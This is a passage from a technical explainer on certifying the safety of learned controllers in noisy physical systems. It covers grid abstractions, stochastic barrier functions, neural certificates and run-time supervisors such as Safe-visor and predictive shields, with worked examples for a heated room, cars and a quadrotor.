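On the coarsest grid, nearly two thirds of the band is lost. The calculated limit on the fallback's risk falls as the grid gets finer. Even on the finest grid, the supervisor needs only a fortieth of the time between two steps. The main experiment uses the 40 × 40 grid. Halving ε takes roughly four times as many cells, because the motor has two state variables. The table of transition probabilities has an entry for every pair of cells, so it becomes about sixteen times larger.

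### Fewer variables, less memory

The model soon becomes impractically large as variables are added. The two-car system has three variables: the gap and the speeds of both cars. Zhong and colleagues consider a grid with 100 intervals for each variable, which gives a million cells. With 20 possible inputs, the model needs 20 trillion transition probabilities, which would take up about 149,000 GB.

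They avoid this by first simplifying the model. Balanced truncation, a standard method, gives an approximate equation with a single variable that follows the gap between the cars. They divide its range into 100 cells and add a sink, which makes 101 states, and the table of probabilities then takes up about 1.55 MB. The model can have fewer variables than the plant because the (ε, δ)-relation compares only their outputs. They acknowledge that how far a system can be simplified depends on its structure and on the method.

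The simplification makes the match much looser. For the cars, ε is 0.7984, so to be sure that the real gap is between 0 and 3, the controller has to bring the model's gap to between about 0.8 and 2.2, less than half of the original range.

δ is not zero here because the noise affects the gap and the leading car's speed differently. A model with one variable can't reproduce both effects, so a large enough disturbance can push the car system and its model too far apart. The designers choose ε so that the match holds for every disturbance in the central 99% of the bell curve, and δ = 0.01 covers the rest. Covering more of the curve would make δ smaller but require a larger ε. This δ is acceptable because the task lasts only a few steps and has a tolerance of 10%, but it would be too large for the seven-minute motor run. A designer who wants both a simplified model and a long horizon therefore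 needs a plant whose noise the smaller model can reproduce almost exactly.

### Including the neural network in the abstraction

All these models leave out the learned controller, because the fallback's risk doesn't depend on it. An early abstraction by Bacci and Parker does include a neural network, and it gives an upper limit on that network's own failure probability.

Their abstract states are boxes, each with a range for every variable. Their program computes bounds on the network's output over a whole box. If the bounds don't show that the network always chooses a particular action there, or never does, the program cuts the box in half and tries again, down to a set precision. For each piece, it calculates a box that contains every state the system could reach next. The pieces become the options in a Markov decision process, and the recursion takes the maximum over them because the true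 state could be in any piece.

The tests use networks with three layers of 64 units, trained to balance a pendulum or a pole on a cart. The only randomness is a 20% chance that each action executes twice, so the calculation doesn't require integrating over a bell curve. For a horizon of seven steps, the pendulum model grew to about 160,000 states. The program then repeatedly split the starting regions with high risk bounds and recalculated those bounds, which brought the total to about 225,000 states after 50 rounds. The cart model reached about 75,000 states. On a four-core desktop computer, the computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart.

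The motor's fallback, by contrast, covers 21,000 steps with 1,601 states. The systems are too different to compare directly, but figures like these may be why designers prefer to compute a guarantee that doesn't involve the network.

### What current tools can handle

The models reported in 2025 are still modest in size. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents results from a friendly competition between programs that verify or control noisy systems. One program, IMPaCT, builds interval models and spreads the work over many processors. For a model of automated anaesthesia with three variables, it used 2,541 states and 16 inputs. The transition limits took about a minute to compute and filled 775 MB, and finding a controller for ten time steps took less than four seconds. For a building model with four variables, IMPaCT used 1,225 states and 48 MB.

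The grid for the heated room has 2,000 cells for a single variable. With four variables, 1,225 states allow only about six values for each. The anaesthesia model's grid has 21 values for one variable and 11 for each of the others. Memory and computing time limit how fine such grids can be, and a coarse grid weakens the certified bound.

Other tools in the report reduce the computational burden in different ways. AMYTISS can recalculate transition probabilities as needed instead of storing them, which saves memory but takes more time. IntervalMDP.jl uses the system's structure, such as variables that evolve separately, to get tighter bounds with less memory. SySCoRe combines a grid with a simplified model, as Zhong and colleagues do for the cars. According to Abate and colleagues, its error does not grow in proportion to the horizon, and it can give useful bounds even without a time limit.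 It is designed for tasks that a finite run can complete, and under the recursion for such tasks, δ stops accumulating once the task is done, whereas a rule that the system must keep obeying has no such end point.

The competition's organisers note that grid-based tools often struggle with many variables, and they added simplified versions of several test problems to let more tools take part. The vehicle problem, for example, has seven continuous variables in its original version and three in its simplified one. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that the number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, although simplified models and methods that split a system into parts reduce the difficulty.

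## Can the chance be bounded without dividing the state space into cells?

Instead of calculating a risk for every cell in a grid, the designer can look for a stochastic barrier function. This is a single formula that gives every state a number, which is high in unsafe states and low where runs start. If the number grows only slowly on average from one step to the next, the plant is unlikely to reach the unsafe set in the time available, so the designer doesn't have to calculate the risk itself.

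### The conditions and the bound

Take a plant with a fixed controller, for instance the fallback. A function B of the state is a barrier function for this plant if there are two numbers γ and c, neither of them negative, such that:

- B(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
- B(x) ≥ 1 in every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ γ in every state where a run may start.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c.

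The probability of entering the unsafe set within H steps is then at most γ + cH.

The proof relies on supermartingales, which are sequences of random amounts whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never more than the present value. The standard example is the money of a gambler who plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with g dollars and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding one dollar is at most g. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching a dollar. The expected final amount is then at least the probability of reaching a dollar, and it cannot exceed g. *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) gives the general result that a non-negative supermartingale starting at g ever reaches a level λ with probability at most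 g/λ.

For the barrier function, the gambler's money corresponds to

W(k) = B(x(k)) + c·(H − k)

The second term is an allowance for growth that shrinks by c at every step. The proof then has four steps:

1. W is never negative within the horizon, because neither term is.
2. While the plant is safe, B grows by at most c on average and the allowance shrinks by exactly c. The expected value of W therefore does not rise, and W is a supermartingale if its value is frozen at the first failure.
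3. At a failure B is at least 1, so W is at least 1 too.
4. At the start, W is at most γ + cH.

The probability that W ever reaches 1 is therefore at most γ + cH, and the plant cannot fail without W reaching 1.

With γ = 0.001, c = 0.00001 and H = 600, the bound is 0.001 + 0.006 = 0.007, or 0.7%. Most of it comes from the growth term, so doubling the horizon nearly doubles the bound, to 1.3%. At 99,900 steps the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative.

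*On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) traces the argument to H. J. Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control*. Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas developed barrier certificates for noisy systems in a 2007 article. According to *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025), the first such certificates covered an infinite horizon, which corresponds to c = 0. The heated room cannot have a useful barrier of this kind, because Gaussian noise eventually drives the temperature out of the band under any controller. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) credits Steinhardt and Tedrake with extending the certificates in 2012 to finite horizons, where c may be positive.

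### A barrier for the heated room

The room is simple enough for a barrier written by hand. Suppose the fallback always sets the heater so that the expected next temperature is as close to 20 °C as possible, and let

B(x) = (x − 20)¹⁰

B is never negative, equals 1 at 19 and 21 °C, and is larger outside the band. Its expected increase in one step is largest from exactly 20 °C, where B is zero and the noise alone raises its expected next value to 945 × 0.2¹⁰, so c is about 0.000097. If runs start between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, γ is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Over 40 steps the bound comes to 0.49%, within the 1% tolerance. This calculation fits on a page, whereas the grid needed 100 million transition probabilities.

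The bound depends heavily on the exponent. With the square of x − 20, c equals the noise variance, 0.04, so 40 steps alone add 160% to the bound. The fourth power gives a bound of about 25%.

Even the tenth power gives a loose bound near the edges of the band. At 19.01 °C, where Zhong and colleagues start their run, B is already 0.90, although the fallback can keep the real risk there below 1%. For a run that starts at 20 °C, the bound is 0.39% and the real risk is about 0.002%.

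### Searching with polynomials

For most plants nobody can guess a good barrier, so a program has to search for one. The usual method restricts B to polynomials up to a chosen degree and treats the coefficients as unknowns. The program must then ensure that certain polynomials are never negative. This is hard to check directly, so the program requires each one to be a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is a stronger condition but easier to check. For example, x⁴ − 2x² + 1 is never negative because it equals (x² − 1)².

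Most of the barrier conditions apply only in part of the state space. The room's temperature x is in the safe band when s(x) = 1 − (x − 20)² is at least zero. To prove that a polynomial p is non-negative there, the program looks for a sum of squares ξ such that p − ξ·s is also a sum of squares. Inside the band, ξ·s cannot be negative, so p cannot be negative. The proof covers every temperature in the band without using cells or sample points.

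The search is a convex optimisation problem, a type that standard software solves reliably. It is convex because the expected next value of B depends linearly on B's coefficients and otherwise requires only averages of powers of the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, these averages are σ² for the square, 3σ⁴ for the fourth power, 15σ⁶ for the sixth, and so on. The solver chooses the coefficients, γ and c together to minimise γ + cH. Chen and colleagues write out such a program, assuming, as is usual, that polynomials describe both the plant and the regions.

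The problem becomes harder if the designer also wants to find the controller, because the expected next value of B then depends on both the controller and the barrier, and the optimisation is generally no longer convex. Laurenti and Lahijanian describe the common workaround, which alternates between finding a barrier for the current controller and improving the controller for that barrier.

### Barriers compared with grids

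Barriers and grids look like unrelated methods, but Laurenti and Lahijanian show that both approximate the same backward recursion. Let F(x, n) be the probability that the fallback fails within n steps from state x. The claim is that

F(x, n) ≤ B(x) + c·n

With no steps left, F is 1 in unsafe states, where B is at least 1, and 0 in safe states, where B is at least 0. Now suppose the claim holds for n steps. In an unsafe state F is still 1 and B still at least 1. From a safe state x,

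F(x, n+1) = E[F(x′, n)] ≤ E[B(x′)] + c·n ≤ B(x) + c·(n+1)

so the claim holds for n+1 steps as well. This leads to the same γ + cH bound without supermartingales. An interval grid also keeps an upper limit on F, but recalculates it for each cell at each step. A barrier adds the same c everywhere, every time.

Bounding the chance without cells is less accurate. Laurenti and Lahijanian compare the two methods on the small system from the previous section, where the state moves only by noise and must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps.

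| Method | Certified probability of staying safe |
|---|---|
| Polynomial barrier, degree 2 | 0.1% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 4 | 82.75% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 8 | 83.79% |
| Polynomial barrier, degree 12 or 16 | 83.86% |
| Neural-network barrier | 80.2% |
| Grid with cells of width 0.1 | about 75% |
| Grid with cells of width 0.02 | 97.5% |
| True value | 98.84% |

The best barrier gives a bound of about 16%, while the true risk is just over 1%. Raising the degree from 12 to 16 leaves the bound unchanged to four digits. The bound is loose because c has to cover the fastest growth anywhere in the safe set, even in states the plant rarely visits. In an extreme case, a function that is 1 in unsafe states and 0 in safe ones matches the risk exactly when no steps are left. But from a state right at the limit, the next step fails half the time, so c is 0.5 and the bound for ten steps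 is 500%. A flatter function has a smaller c but a larger γ. Laurenti and Lahijanian conclude that bounds from this type of barrier have no general guarantee of approaching the true probability, while bounds from interval grids do approach it as the cells shrink. For the same reason, a controller designed with a barrier is usually not the safest one available.

The paper compares computing effort by counting optimisation problems, not by measuring running times, and warns that the two need not match. A grid requires one small linear program per cell and step, about a thousand for the finer grid in the table. The barrier requires a single, larger problem.

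Barriers also become harder to compute as the number of variables grows. A polynomial of degree 6 has 7 coefficients with one variable, 210 with four and 8,008 with ten, and a plant with more variables may also need a polynomial of higher degree. Barriers are most attractive when the plant has few variables and a polynomial equation, and the designer can accept a loose bound.

### Tightening the bound

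Since the weakness lies in using one function and one growth limit for the whole run, a natural remedy is to use a different barrier at each step. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, define a function B(x, n) for each number n of steps left. The growth condition now links neighbouring functions:

E[B(x′, n−1)] ≤ B(x, n) + cₙ

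The bound is γ plus the sum of all the cₙ, where γ is an upper bound on B(x, H) over the starting states. If every B(x, n) equalled the true risk F(x, n), all the cₙ could be zero and the bound would be exact. The functions can also account for a moving obstacle, because each one has to be at least 1 only where the obstacle is at the corresponding time step.

The solver has more unknowns, but each polynomial can be much simpler. The next table gives the best results for each approach, with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

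| System | Steps | Single barrier | Time (s) | One barrier per step | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, 1 variable | 20 | 82% | 149 | 90% | 7 |
| Unstable, 2 variables | 20 | 19% | 185 | 89% | 24 |
| Car, 4 variables | 10 | 12% | 743 | 87% | 802 |
| Quadrotor with moving obstacle, 4 variables | 10 | 21% | 912 | 95% | 743 |

For the two-variable system, the single barrier had degree 24, while the separate ones had degree 6. The certified failure probabilities in the last column of results still range from 5% to 13%. Mazouz and colleagues found similar failure rates when they simulated the car and the quadrotor, so most of the remaining risk for those two seems to come from the systems themselves rather than from a loose bound.

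A certified probability can also be low only because the polynomials were too simple. In another test, an oscillator has a certified safety probability of 40% over ten steps and 99% over fifteen, even though a longer run cannot be safer than a shorter one. The ten-step figure is lower because its calculation used polynomials of degree 2, while the fifteen-step calculation used degree 4.

Chen and colleagues keep a single barrier but relax the conditions on it. Their growth condition allows the expected next value to be as large as B(x)/α + β, where α is a factor and β takes the place of c. Earlier methods also used such factors, but restricted α and β so that the proof would work in unsafe states. Chen and colleagues found that it is enough to check those states at the two ends of the horizon. The practical gain is small so far. In their first example, the exact risk over 50 steps is 23.2%,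 the best older bound is 59.0% and the new bound is 58.9%. In the second, a random walk over 20 steps, the new conditions give a best bound of 19%, the same as one of the older methods. Their method finds a valid barrier at every value of α they tested, whereas each older method works for only some of those values.

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) proves that whenever a continuous-time system meets its safety requirement with some margin, there is a polynomial barrier that certifies this. The proof requires noise that acts in every direction and a safe set with a sufficiently smooth boundary. A solver may still not find the polynomial in reasonable time, and the paper leaves scalable algorithms to future work.

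### Neural networks as barriers

Many plants have equations that are not polynomial. For these, researchers use a program called the learner to train a neural network as the barrier. The trained network may violate the barrier conditions in some states, so a second program, the verifier, tries to prove that it satisfies them in every state. If the proof fails, the verifier returns the states where it failed. The learner retrains the network with these counterexamples, and then the verifier checks it again.

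Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees*, use the loop for tasks in which the plant must reach a target without entering the unsafe set. It can train a controller from scratch, check an existing one, or adjust one that does not pass. Their certificate is a reach-avoid supermartingale, a non-negative function R with three further properties for a required success probability p:

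- R is at most 1 where runs start.
- R is at least 1/(1−p) in the unsafe set.
- From every state outside the target where R is at most 1/(1−p), the expected value of R falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

By the gambler's argument, R rises from 1 to 1/(1−p) with probability at most 1−p. In all other runs the plant eventually reaches the target, because a non-negative function cannot keep falling by ε forever. Žikelić and colleagues note that, without a target and with ε = 0, these are the conditions for the barriers of Prajna and co-authors. Multiplying R by 1−p turns it into a barrier with γ = 1−p and c = 0.

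The guarantee has no time limit, but a run only has to stay safe until it reaches the target, so the guarantee doesn't conflict with the result that unbounded noise eventually causes a failure. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), which builds on this method, also assumes that the noise is bounded.

### What the verifier has to check

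The condition on expected decrease is the hardest to verify because it has to hold in infinitely many states and involves an average over the noise. There is no known general formula for a neural network's average output over a noise distribution, so the verifier divides the range of the noise into small pieces, multiplies the probability of each piece by an upper limit on R within that piece, and adds up the results.

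The method checks the certificate's decrease at the points of a mesh that covers the state space. To cover the states in between, it requires the decrease at each point to exceed a margin τK, where τ is the mesh size and K bounds how much the decrease can change per unit of distance. K is larger if the certificate, the plant or the controller is more sensitive to small changes in the state.

The verifier therefore still divides the state space into cells, but it checks each one separately, without a table of transition probabilities between pairs of cells and without repeating the calculation for every step of the horizon. It can also limit refinement of the mesh to the places where a check fails. However, the number of mesh points still grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points per variable, there are 10,000 for two variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for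 six.

Higher safety levels require an even finer mesh. R must rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 100 in the unsafe set for p = 99%, and to at least a million for p = 99.9999%. In the second case, if the starting and unsafe sets are one unit apart, R has a slope of about a million somewhere between them. R is between 0 and 1 in the starting set, so its expected decrease there is at most 1, and the margin τK must be smaller than that decrease. If neither the plant nor the controller changes the size of small differences, the mesh points must therefore be less than about a millionth of a unit apart.

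Badings and colleagues avoid most of this by training the network to represent the logarithm of R. The network's output then has to rise only from 0 to 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. This makes the decrease condition somewhat harder to satisfy, but they report that the lower threshold matters more in practice. They also calculate tighter limits on the steepness of neural networks, which is intractable to compute exactly. With both improvements, they verified controllers for reach-avoid tasks at probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

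That is far above the levels in the polynomial benchmarks, but the tasks differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. The certificate also applies to only one controller. A designer who obtains one for the learned controller itself may not need a supervisor, but has to run the verifier again after any retraining.

A more recent proposal would take certificates from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces many learned controllers. This training often estimates a value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with suitable rewards, a constant minus this value function is a supermartingale certificate. This would make a separate search for a certificate unnecessary, although someone would still have to check the result. So far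 the theory covers only rules that the controller satisfies with probability 1, so it cannot certify a tolerance such as 1%. The experiments use a small grid world with finitely many states.

### Using a barrier in the supervisor

With a finite model, the supervisor can calculate the risk of a proposed action from the least risk V*. With a barrier, it can use the inequality F(x, n) ≤ B(x) + cn instead. Suppose the learned controller proposes action u in state x with n steps left. The plant takes the action and moves to x′, and the fallback then has to keep it safe for n−1 steps. The risk is at most

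E[B(x′) | x, u] + c·(n − 1)

This is also an upper limit on the action risk q(x, u, n), because q assumes the safest possible controller after the first step, and that controller is at least as safe as the fallback.

In the heated room, suppose the learned controller proposes to leave the heater off at the first of the 40 steps. At 20.2 °C, the expected next temperature is 19.73 °C and the tenth-power barrier gives a bound of 0.6%, which a supervisor with a tolerance of 1% can accept. At 20 °C, the expected next temperature is 19.54 °C and the bound is 3.0%, so the supervisor must reject the proposal. The real risk there is only about 0.4%, which a fine grid would have shown to be acceptable. At 19.01 °C, even full heating has a bound of 4.3%, so this barrier could not certify a run that starts there.

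A supervisor with a loose bound is therefore still safe, but it overrides the learned controller more often. In return, the run-time check is simple when the barrier and the plant are both polynomial. The expected value is then a polynomial in the state and the proposed action, so the supervisor can evaluate it directly from the measured state, without storing a table of risks or running a finite model beside the plant. With a separate barrier for each step, the supervisor uses B(x′, n−1) and replaces c·(n−1) with the sum c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁. A neural barrier needs more computation, because the supervisor has to bound an average over the noise for each proposal before the next input is due.

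## How does the supervisor decide whether to accept an action?

The simplest acceptance rule compares the action risk with the tolerance. In state x with n steps left, the supervisor lets the proposed action u through if

q(x, u, n) ≤ η

and otherwise applies the fallback's action. In the machine with the states "middle" and "edge", the fast action from the middle has an action risk of 0.0057 with three steps left. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.01 therefore accepts it, while one with a tolerance of 0.005 refuses it and substitutes the gentle action.

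The action risk q assumes that the fallback takes over from the next step, although the supervisor may accept more proposals. The assumption works because the supervisor can always hand control to the fallback by rejecting all later proposals. So q is the part of the risk that the supervisor can't remove by switching to the fallback after u has been applied.

However, this rule compares every action with the whole tolerance, even if earlier steps have already used up part of it. In the heated room at 19.01 °C, even full heating leaves a 0.6% chance that the temperature will be below 19 °C at the next reading. If the room is still safe at that reading, the rule again allows a 1% risk for the rest of the run, although the designer promised 1% for the whole six hours. The Safe-visor supervisor therefore records the risks already taken during a run. Before it uses that record, it has to check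 that its calculations still apply to the plant.

### Keeping the model matched to the plant

The supervisor's calculations are meaningful only while the plant matches the finite model that runs beside it. The fallback's inputs preserve this match by construction, but the network's proposals don't come from the model and may break the match. So in Zhong and colleagues' version of the architecture with an error bound, the supervisor looks for a model input that would keep the two matched with probability at least 1−δ if the plant executed the proposed action. If none exists, it rejects the proposal without calculating its risk.

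The search is short because the model has finitely many inputs. For each input, a program predicts the next states of the plant and the model without noise and measures the distance between them. That distance must be at most ε − γ, where γ is a margin for noise and rounding that the designer computes in advance. In their study of a quadrotor following a ground vehicle, Zhong and colleagues use ε = 0.0674 and γ = 0.0152. If the quadrotor and its model are in the same state, a proposed acceleration passes if it is within about 1.8 metres per second squared of an allowed model input. The quadrotor's acceleration can range from −2.5 to 2.5 metres per second squared. When the two states differ, each model input allows a narrower range of proposed accelerations.

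If several model inputs pass this test, the supervisor uses the one with the highest estimated risk. If it accepts the proposal, it also applies that input to the model.

### The history-based rule

The second check estimates the risk over the whole horizon. Let s₁ be the probability that the plant would survive the first step, given the state it was in and the input it received, let s₂ be the same for the second step, and so on. At step k, the supervisor accepts u if

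s₁ · s₂ · … · s_k · (1 − q(x(k), u, H − k)) ≥ 1 − η

The first k factors cover the path so far, and the last is the probability of staying safe for the rest of the horizon if the plant receives u now and the fallback's inputs afterwards. Zhong and colleagues introduced this "history-based" rule in the first Safe-visor paper, which had no matching check.

The table shows the rule applied to the heated room, with a tolerance of 1% and a network that always proposes to leave the heater off. The run starts at 19.01 °C, where the supervisor refuses the proposal and the fallback runs the heater at full power. A few steps later the room has reached 20 °C, and the supervisor accepts the proposal to leave the heater off.

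| Run so far | Product of survival probabilities | Largest action risk allowed now | Lowest temperature for leaving the heater off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steps yet | 1 | 1.00% | 19.93 °C |
| Full heating at 19.01 °C | 0.9937 | 0.38% | 20.00 °C |
| Heater then off at 20 °C | 0.9902 | 0.02% | 20.18 °C |

The first step, when the fallback is in control, uses more than half of the allowance. The rule counts the fallback's risks as well as the network's, because both contribute to the total that the designer has to limit. It also counts past risks that did not cause a failure in this run, because they will cause failures in other runs from the same starting point.

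A single dangerous moment can therefore exclude the network for the rest of the run. When the three-state machine first reaches the edge, it has only a 95% chance of surviving the next step. Even if it returns safely to the middle, the product is 0.95, and no later proposal can raise it to the 0.99 that a 1% tolerance requires. The fallback then controls the machine until the horizon ends.

### Why the supervisor uses only the observed path

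Ideally, the supervisor would calculate the total risk from the starting state for the combined system of network, supervisor and fallback. In the 2019 paper, Zhong and colleagues consider a proposal acceptable only if the total risk stays within the tolerance when the fallback makes every later decision.

To calculate that total, the supervisor would need to have the combined system's action in every state at every earlier step. But a run passes through only one state per step. After ten steps in the room example, the run has covered 10 of the 20,000 combinations of temperature cell and step. For the others, the supervisor has no information about what the network would have proposed or whether the proposal would have been accepted.

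Querying the network about the other states wouldn't solve the problem in general. Zhong and colleagues assume that nobody can predict the network's action in a state before the plant reaches it, and that the action may change with time. They write that if the action were predictable, it might be possible to verify the network directly and do without the supervisor.

The history-based rule avoids the problem by using only the states and inputs of the current run. Zhong and colleagues present a theorem that the total failure probability then stays within η, although testing one path at a time does not automatically limit the average over all paths.

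### Errors, opponents and tasks

In the later versions, the supervisor also corrects the survival probabilities for the gap between model and plant, using the same δ and ε as the recursion for the least risk. If the rule depends on the past, the survival probabilities also depend on the automaton's memory.

One of the quadrotor's rules needs such a memory. Along the north axis, the quadrotor must stay within 0.5 metres of the vehicle for one minute. If it comes within 0.3 metres, it must also be within 0.4 metres at the next step and 0.45 metres at the step after.

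The supervisor treats the vehicle's driver as an opponent and assumes the most harmful possible acceleration, both for each past step and for the rest of the horizon. It does this for past steps even though it has observed the vehicle's actual acceleration by the time it updates the product. A run can therefore use up its allowance even if the driver never did anything dangerous.

For a task that the plant must complete, such as closing the gap between two cars, the estimate has two parts. The first is the probability that the task is still unfinished and the model still matches, multiplied by the probability that the fallback will fail to finish the task. The second is the probability that the model has stopped matching at some point. The history has the opposite effect here, because an earlier step that offered a good chance of completing the task lowers the estimated risk from then on,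 even if the task is still unfinished.

The supervisor repeats the following procedure at every step:

1. It reads the plant's state, updates the automaton's memory and moves the model to the corresponding state.
2. It multiplies the stored product by the survival probability of the step just completed.
3. It obtains the network's proposal and the fallback's input.
4. It looks for model inputs that would preserve the match. If it finds none, it applies the fallback's input.
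5. Otherwise it estimates the total risk, and applies the proposal if the estimate is at most η and the fallback's input if it is higher.
6. It stores the model input that corresponds to its decision, because the next update of the product depends on it.

### Computing time

These steps are fast because the designer has already calculated the transition probabilities and the least risks. In the heated-room example, updating the product takes one look-up and one multiplication, however long the run has lasted. The action risk is a sum over the model's states, with about 2,000 terms. On a desktop processor, the supervisor took an average of 33 microseconds per decision, and decisions were nine minutes apart. The traffic model has ten times as many cells, but its supervisor took 32 microseconds, so the sum probably accounts for little of the time.

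The quadrotor's supervisor has more to compute. Its grid has 2,000 cells, but it has to check 12 possible vehicle accelerations and every model input that preserves the match. Each decision took about 2.4 milliseconds in simulation. In experiments with a real quadrotor, decisions took an average of 3.4 milliseconds for the north axis and 4.2 for the east axis, with a new decision due every 100 milliseconds.

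The times in the real experiments varied, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 2.1 milliseconds, so a decision could occasionally be late even if the average time is short enough. The designer can treat a missing decision as a refusal, as in Sha's sorting example. Speed is more likely to become a problem with larger models, because the number of operations is proportional to the number of model states.

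### Predictive shields

A supervisor can also avoid using probabilities and accept an action only if the plant is certain to remain where a trusted controller can keep it safe. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designer already has such a controller and knows the region where it works. The supervisor accepts an action if every possible next state lies in this region. Since the trusted controller can always keep the plant in the region, a run that starts there never breaks the safety rule.

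A shield that checks only one step ahead tends to intervene late. The learner may then stay near the border of the safe region or get stuck because the shield keeps blocking the route its policy takes. Jin and colleagues therefore follow the learned policy N steps ahead through every possible outcome. If any branch leaves the region, the shield triggers replanning. The replanning step copies the learner's estimates of how good each action is in nearby states, improves them in a simulation with the shield active, and uses the revised estimates to pick an action.

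The chosen action still has to pass the one-step check, so the safety guarantee doesn't depend on N. Looking further ahead only helps find a better detour. In tests on small grid worlds, a short lookahead was often enough to find the best path.

This is a hard guarantee, so it can be met only if the plant has actions that cannot lead to failure. Jin and colleagues count any transition that the structure of the environment allows, even if its probability is zero. In the three-state machine, the supervisor would reject every action from the middle state when two or more steps remain, because even the gentle action can lead to the edge and then to failure. In the heated room, it would likewise reject every heater setting if the noise were Gaussian.

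Other rules rely on an estimate of risk instead of certainty. Jin and colleagues describe a shield by He and co-authors that simulates possible futures in a learned model and intervenes when the estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes Recovery RL, in which a neural network learns from examples of violations to estimate the probability that the proposed action will lead to another, with less weight on violations further in the future. A recovery controller takes over if the estimate is too high. This resembles the basic test with a learned value in place of q, so it can't guarantee a limit on the total risk unless someone also bounds the error of that value.

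The second method, SAILR, rejects a proposed action if its estimated future cost is sufficiently higher than that of the backup controller's action. Because this comparison is relative, SAILR accepts the proposal when both actions are about equally dangerous, even if both are very dangerous.

### Limiting how fast the safety probability may fall

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, use a long-term safety probability but check only its immediate change. Let L(x) be the probability that the plant stays safe for the next T steps from state x under some reference controller. The rule limits how much L may be expected to fall at each step. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance*, give a version for discrete time. In its simplest form, and with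 time measured in steps, an action is permitted if

E[L(x′)] ≥ (1 − a) · L(x) + a · (1 − η)

where x′ is the next state and a is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose that η is 1%, a is 0.25 and the plant currently has a 99.8% chance of staying safe. The action may lower the expected chance to 99.6% but no further. If the current chance is 98.5%, below the required 99%, the action has to raise it to at least 98.625%.

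If L averages at least 1−η over all runs at one step, then so does the right-hand side, and therefore so does L at the next step. If the plant starts with L at least 1−η, the average of L therefore stays at least 1−η at every later step, provided that the controller always finds a permitted action.

The long-term probability can also be the highest that any controller could achieve, an option in the 2024 paper. L(x) is then 1 − V*(x, T), and the discrete rule becomes

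q(x, u, T+1) ≤ (1 − a) · V*(x, T) + a · η

The supervisor accepts an action if the action risk is at most a weighted average of the current least risk and the tolerance η, where a is the weight on the tolerance. With a = 1, this is the basic test with a horizon of T+1 steps. A smaller a makes the rule stricter in safe states. In the three-state machine, with T = 3 and η = 0.01, the fast action from the middle has a risk of 0.0062. It passes with a = 1, where the limit is 0.01, but fails with a = 0.5, where the limit is 0.0055.

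The same example shows that sometimes no action is permitted. At the edge, the limit with a = 0.5 is 0.032, but the only available action has a risk of 0.054. The theorem doesn't apply to such a machine, because it assumes that the controller can satisfy the constraint at every step.

The Safe-visor supervisor applies either the network's action or the fallback's, whereas this rule also allows the network's action to be adjusted. If the input enters the plant's equation linearly, it also enters the continuous-time constraint linearly, and a standard solver can find the permitted input closest to the network's proposal. A controller that plans ahead can also plan over a shorter period than T, because the constraint on its first step already accounts for the longer horizon. Wang, Deng and co-authors use their version to keep a simulated car in its lane on a slippery road. A large language model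 translates the driver's instructions into a definition of the safe set, and the certificate is used to maintain safety in real time.

### Fixed and renewed horizons

The two Safe-visor checks and the certificate also differ in the period they protect. The Safe-visor supervisor calculates up to a fixed end time, so each calculation covers fewer steps than the last. The discrete certificate always covers the next T steps. Wang, Jing and co-authors allow either a fixed end or a moving horizon in their continuous version.

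When the horizon has a fixed end, the supervisor accepts risky actions more readily as the end approaches. Using the basic test with a tolerance of 0.004, it refuses the machine's fast action when three or two steps remain but accepts it at the last step, where the action's risk is zero. If it instead looks three steps ahead at every step, the risk stays at 0.0057 and the supervisor always refuses the action.

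A renewed horizon therefore suits a plant that runs without a planned end, but the guarantee is weaker over a long run. At any given step, the next T steps will be safe with probability at least 1−η. The risks of successive windows add up, like those of successive six-hour periods in the heated room.

The certificate's guarantee is also an average over runs. The average can be 99% even if one run in fifty has only a 50% chance of staying safe, provided all the others are certain to stay safe. The discrete version is further limited because it defines L by what the reference controller would do from that point on, while the constrained controller supplies the actual inputs.

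### Wrappers that protect the goal

Under the rules above, a plant may stay safe but never complete its task. Malaniya and colleagues put completing the task first. Their program, CALF-Wrapper, chooses between a learned controller and a fallback so that the plant reaches a set of goal states and stays there. They assume that the fallback can already do this, but poorly. For example, a robot arm might have a stable fallback that wastes energy and a learned controller that is more efficient but might never settle at the target.

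CALF stands for "Critic as a Lyapunov Function". A critic is a network that many learners train alongside their controller to estimate the future reward from each state. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that proves a system is approaching its goal if it steadily decreases. At each step, the wrapper evaluates the critic once, draws one random number and makes a few comparisons to decide which controller acts. It needs no model of the plant and no further training. A designer can adjust how readily it uses the learned controller.

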